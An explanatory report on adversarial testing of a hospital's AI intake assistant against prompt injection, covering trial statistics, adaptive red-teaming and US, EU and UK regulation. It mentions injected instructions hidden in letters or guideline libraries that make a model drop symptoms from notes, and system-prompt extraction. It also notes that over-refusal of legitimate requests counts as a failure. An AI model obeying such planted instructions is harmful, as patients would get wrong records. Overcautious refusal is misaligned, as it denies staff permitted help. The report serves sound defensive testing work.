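Anything that relies on the model's judgment needs attack trials. Testers should decide in advance what counts as a successful attack and when to check for it. In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, the Asan team's test of flagship models, one attack on Claude 4.5 Sonnet failed only because the model corrected itself after the injected content had appeared. A test that checked earlier turns might have counted that attack as a success. Testers should also record severity separately, as MPIB does.

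Suppose testers make 300 attacks on the intake assistant and none of them changes the note. If the true success rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

If the true success rate of injections were above 1%, 300 trials would produce no successful injections less than 5% of the time. Zero successes in 300 trials therefore puts the 95% upper bound on the rate at about 1%. For other numbers of trials with no successes, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials. A single success in 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%.

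The calculation fails if the trials are not independent. Suppose the testers used only 10 different attacks and ran each one 30 times. If each attack either always works or never does, the repeats add no information, so the testers effectively have 10 trials and the upper bound is 26%. The Asan team's 108 attacked conversations likewise came from only 12 scenarios.

The bound also applies only to attacks like those the testers tried. If all 300 attacks contained an obvious command, the bound would not cover an instruction disguised as a style guide.

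### Why a fixed set of attacks overstates safety

A developer who tests against the same attacks repeatedly will adjust the system until it stops them, which doesn't mean that it stops others. Published attacks may also end up in a model's training data. Even without these problems, a fixed set usually gives the attacker only one try per case. If each try has a 1% chance of success and an attacker makes 300 independent tries, the chance that at least one succeeds is

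P = 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

An assistant with a true rate of 1% could therefore pass the 300-trial test and still be compromised by almost any attacker with 300 tries. An attacker who learns from each failure should need fewer tries. In October 2025, a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reported that most of the published defences they tested failed against attackers who adapted to each defence.

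In an adaptive test, the testers know how the defence works and revise each attack after seeing the result. When the developer fixes a weakness, they attack the new version. They should also have the system prompt, because attackers can often obtain it. Goh and colleagues cite an experiment in which a multi-turn attack raised the average success rate for extracting system prompts from 17.7% to 86.2% across ten models. The testers' report should state how many tries and how much time they had, since "no successes" after 20 tries is much weaker evidence than after 800.

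An adaptive test gives a more realistic estimate of the effort an attacker would need, which the hospital can compare with what the attacker could gain. It still can't prove that no successful attack exists.

### Repeating tests when the model changes

An attack trial measures one model with one prompt at one time. A newer model can be more vulnerable than the one it replaces. In Rashidi's test of template slots, for example, GPT-4.1 mini was more vulnerable than GPT-4o mini. If only the model changes, tests of the surrounding software remain valid, but the hospital has to repeat the attack trials. It should also repeat them after a change to the prompt, the filter or the sources of documents.

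A hospital that rents a model may not know when the model changes. Its contract can specify a version and require notice before an update. The hospital can also run the same tests every night and look for a sudden change in the results. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes a similar proposal that the consultancy made to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in 2024. A fixed set of tests works well here because the aim is to detect a change, not to prove that the system is safe.

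### Recommended practice for hospitals

Goh and colleagues divide responsibility among four groups. Developers screen inputs and filter outputs. The hospital's IT security team authenticates users, limits how many requests each can make, and logs everything the system blocks. Clinical governance committees decide what the system may do, and clinicians approve high-impact actions such as changing a record. Goh and colleagues also recommend starting with a narrow, clearly defined use and repeating adversarial tests as new attacks emerge.

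Goh and colleagues' article is a viewpoint rather than a systematic review, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet validated their framework in practice. One of their measures, screening for known attack patterns, is a weak defence against persuasive text, as Sakib and colleagues' results with PromptGuard 2 showed. Goh and colleagues propose limits on requests mainly to stop overload, but these would also slow an attacker who needs hundreds of tries, and the log might reveal the attempt.

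The checklist's pre-deployment tests cover hidden backdoors, unsafe medical requests and clinical reasoning, but it mentions adversarial testing only as a step after deployment. A hospital should test for prompt injection before the first patient uses the system.

Someone then has to decide whether the results are good enough, ideally using limits set before testing began. A governance committee might refuse to release the intake assistant if any attack removed an emergency symptom from the note, but accept an upper bound of 1% for changes to the note's format. The committee should also compare the remaining risk with the risk of working without the assistant, since busy staff miss symptoms too, and agree on the conditions for switching the assistant off.

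### Which rules bind, and whom

The main US texts are section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), and the August 2026 discussion paper that accompanies FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The table compares them with the main European and British texts.

| Text | Does it bind? | Whom it covers | Adversarial testing |
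|---|---|---|---|
| Section 524B (US) | Yes | Companies seeking FDA authorisation for devices that can connect to the internet | Requires reasonable assurance of security, but no specific attack test |
| FDA cybersecurity guidance | No | Makers of devices that contain software | Recommends it before and after release |
| FDA discussion paper | No | Makers of generative AI devices | Suggests tests that include prompt injection |
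| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Mainly providers of high-risk systems, including many medical devices | Requires protection against manipulated inputs, but does not prescribe red-teaming |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Yes | Developers of the most capable models | Requires it for the model |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Yes | Makers of devices sold in the EU | Requires security and validation, but no specific attack test |
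| UK Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI | No | Developers and operators of AI systems | Asks for security testing before release |

Most of these rules apply to manufacturers and developers. A hospital that buys an assistant usually has to obtain test results through its contract.

### FDA's cybersecurity and AI guidance

Section 524B requires a company to submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, maintain secure development processes and list the device's software components. In its guidance, FDA recommends testing with malformed inputs and misuse cases, and penetration testing, in which testers try to break into the product. Reports should state who the testers were, how independent they were and how long they spent testing. FDA also recommends further testing at regular intervals after release, for example every year.

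A company may use another method, but skipping these tests is risky, because FDA can consider security when deciding whether a device is safe and effective. Prompt injection is not on the list of recommended tests, though an attack through a letter would fit under misuse. FDA also asks companies to analyse attacks that could harm many patients at once. For the intake assistant, that analysis should include an instruction planted in the guideline library.

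One part of the guidance fits language models badly. FDA's examples of changes unlikely to affect cybersecurity, for which companies can submit less documentation, include a new algorithm that leaves the software's structure and connections unchanged. Replacing one language model with another could match that description, even though it can greatly change how often injections succeed. FDA does say it will consider known security concerns whatever the type of change.

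Companies can also get some changes approved in advance. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, a company that follows an authorised change-control plan does not need to file a supplement for each change to an approved device. For a language model, such a plan should include new attack trials.

FDA's guidance specific to AI devices is less settled. The agency issued draft guidance on AI-enabled device software in January 2025 (FDA, 2025) and plans a final version, MedTech Dive reports. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, reviewers are already asking more about AI security, including data poisoning and access to personal data, sometimes for products that never connect to the internet.

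### The August 2026 discussion paper

FDA's discussion paper proposes the tests closest to those described here. Innolitics reports that the paper proposes ten groups of tests, chosen according to a device's use and risk. One group covers prompt injection, emotional manipulation and conversations that gradually drift outside the device's purpose. A device that refuses too many legitimate requests would also fail. The tests would apply to the finished product rather than the underlying model alone, which makes sense because templates, tools and filters all affect what an injection can do.

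FDA states that these ideas are for discussion, and that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not set out what evidence companies will have to submit. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the agency received more than 500 comments. *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), by the law firm Covington, estimates that formal policy could be months or years away. It also notes that FDA's paper does not settle which generative AI functions count as medical devices, so the intake assistant's status is uncertain.

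FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device's release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which sells help with FDA submissions, strongly supports this. The exchange may work for common errors, which will show up in a sample of real cases. It is a poor one for prompt injection, because a system that nobody has attacked can look safe for years.

Accounts differ on whether FDA has authorised any generative AI device. MedTech Dive reports that no device on the market uses the technology in a regulated way. Innolitics says FDA cleared a product from UpDoc in December 2025, and describes it as a conversational model around a fixed protocol. If that description is right, the product resembles the confined designs.

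### European and British rules

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err, a description that fits prompt injection. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists separately, such as emergency patient triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

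The Act already requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to carry out and document adversarial testing. A hospital can benefit from that testing if its vendor uses such a model. But the developer tests for large-scale risks, and has no reason to check whether instructions in a letter can make the model omit chest pain from one clinic's notes.

The EU Medical Device Regulation, which already applies, requires companies to develop software according to the state of the art, including information security, and to verify and validate it. Non-binding EU guidance from 2019 lists fuzz testing, vulnerability scanning and penetration testing as ways to do this.

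The British government's voluntary code for AI in general, published in January 2025, lists indirect prompt injection among the risks that set AI apart from other software. David C's post for the National Cyber Security Centre gives more specific advice on prompt injection, but hospitals do not have to follow it either.

### Whether regulators require adversarial testing

The Asan team wrote in their December 2025 study that FDA and European regulations "lack adversarial-robustness requirements or mandatory red-team evaluation". The claim about robustness requirements is too strong. Section 524B already required reasonable assurance of security for internet-capable devices, and the AI Act contained a robustness duty, although it had not yet taken effect for high-risk systems.

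The second half is largely correct for medical products. None of the binding rules in the table explicitly requires a company to attack its finished medical assistant with prompt injections. The AI Act explicitly requires adversarial testing, but it places that duty on the developers of certain underlying models.

The Asan team also concluded that testing before release fails to detect such vulnerabilities. That may often be true, but the team did not examine any company's submission to a regulator, and a company can run tests that no rule requires. Before buying, a hospital can ask to see any such tests and make the purchase depend on an adaptive test of its own configuration.
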